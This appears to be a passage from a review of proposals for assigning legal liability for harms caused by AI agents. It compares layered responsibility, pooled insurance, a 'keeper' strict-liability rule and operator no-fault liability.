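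In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) divides responsibility by layer, from the people who choose what a model optimizes, through training and deployment, to the user. The more specifically someone intended the kind of result that occurred, the larger that person's share. He argues that an AI's output can always be traced to human choices. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI did it, but it does not settle how large each share should be, and Hilbert concedes that dividing blame among many suppliers is an unsolved problem. He also describes Workday's case as if a court had already found the company liable, when the judge only let the suit continue.

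His suggestions for filling the gap are more useful. Under American law on toxic waste sites, each contributor is liable for the whole cleanup unless it proves that its share is smaller. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for injuries, and about 60% of awards come from settlements that make no finding on cause. Nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance pool. A similar pool could help with AI, where one flaw may affect thousands of customers at once and deter ordinary insurers. A $5 charge on each of a million agent subscriptions would cover fifty losses of $100,000.

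Other proposals make one party liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would adapt Britain's Animals Act 1971 to treat the user as the agent's "keeper", strictly liable if he knew it was dangerous. It acknowledges that the rule is weak when an agent misbehaves for the first time. The rule would also burden someone like Heyneman, who could not have redesigned the agent.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post written after the Hugging Face attack, proposes holding whoever runs a model responsible for its actions as if they had acted themselves. That would be the company for a hosted service and the person running the model for a downloaded one, so the rule could also be applied to open-weight models if the operator can be found. The post would extend the rule to criminal liability. Commenters objected that a dog's owner should pay for a bite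 but not be treated as if he had bitten someone himself.

One commenter gave a better reason to prefer no-fault rules: under negligence, a company that studies its product's dangers creates evidence against itself. Meta's internal research helped New Mexico win, and OpenAI's own count of lost agents is central to California's complaint. If developers had to pay for harm whether or not they were negligent, they would have less reason to avoid this research.
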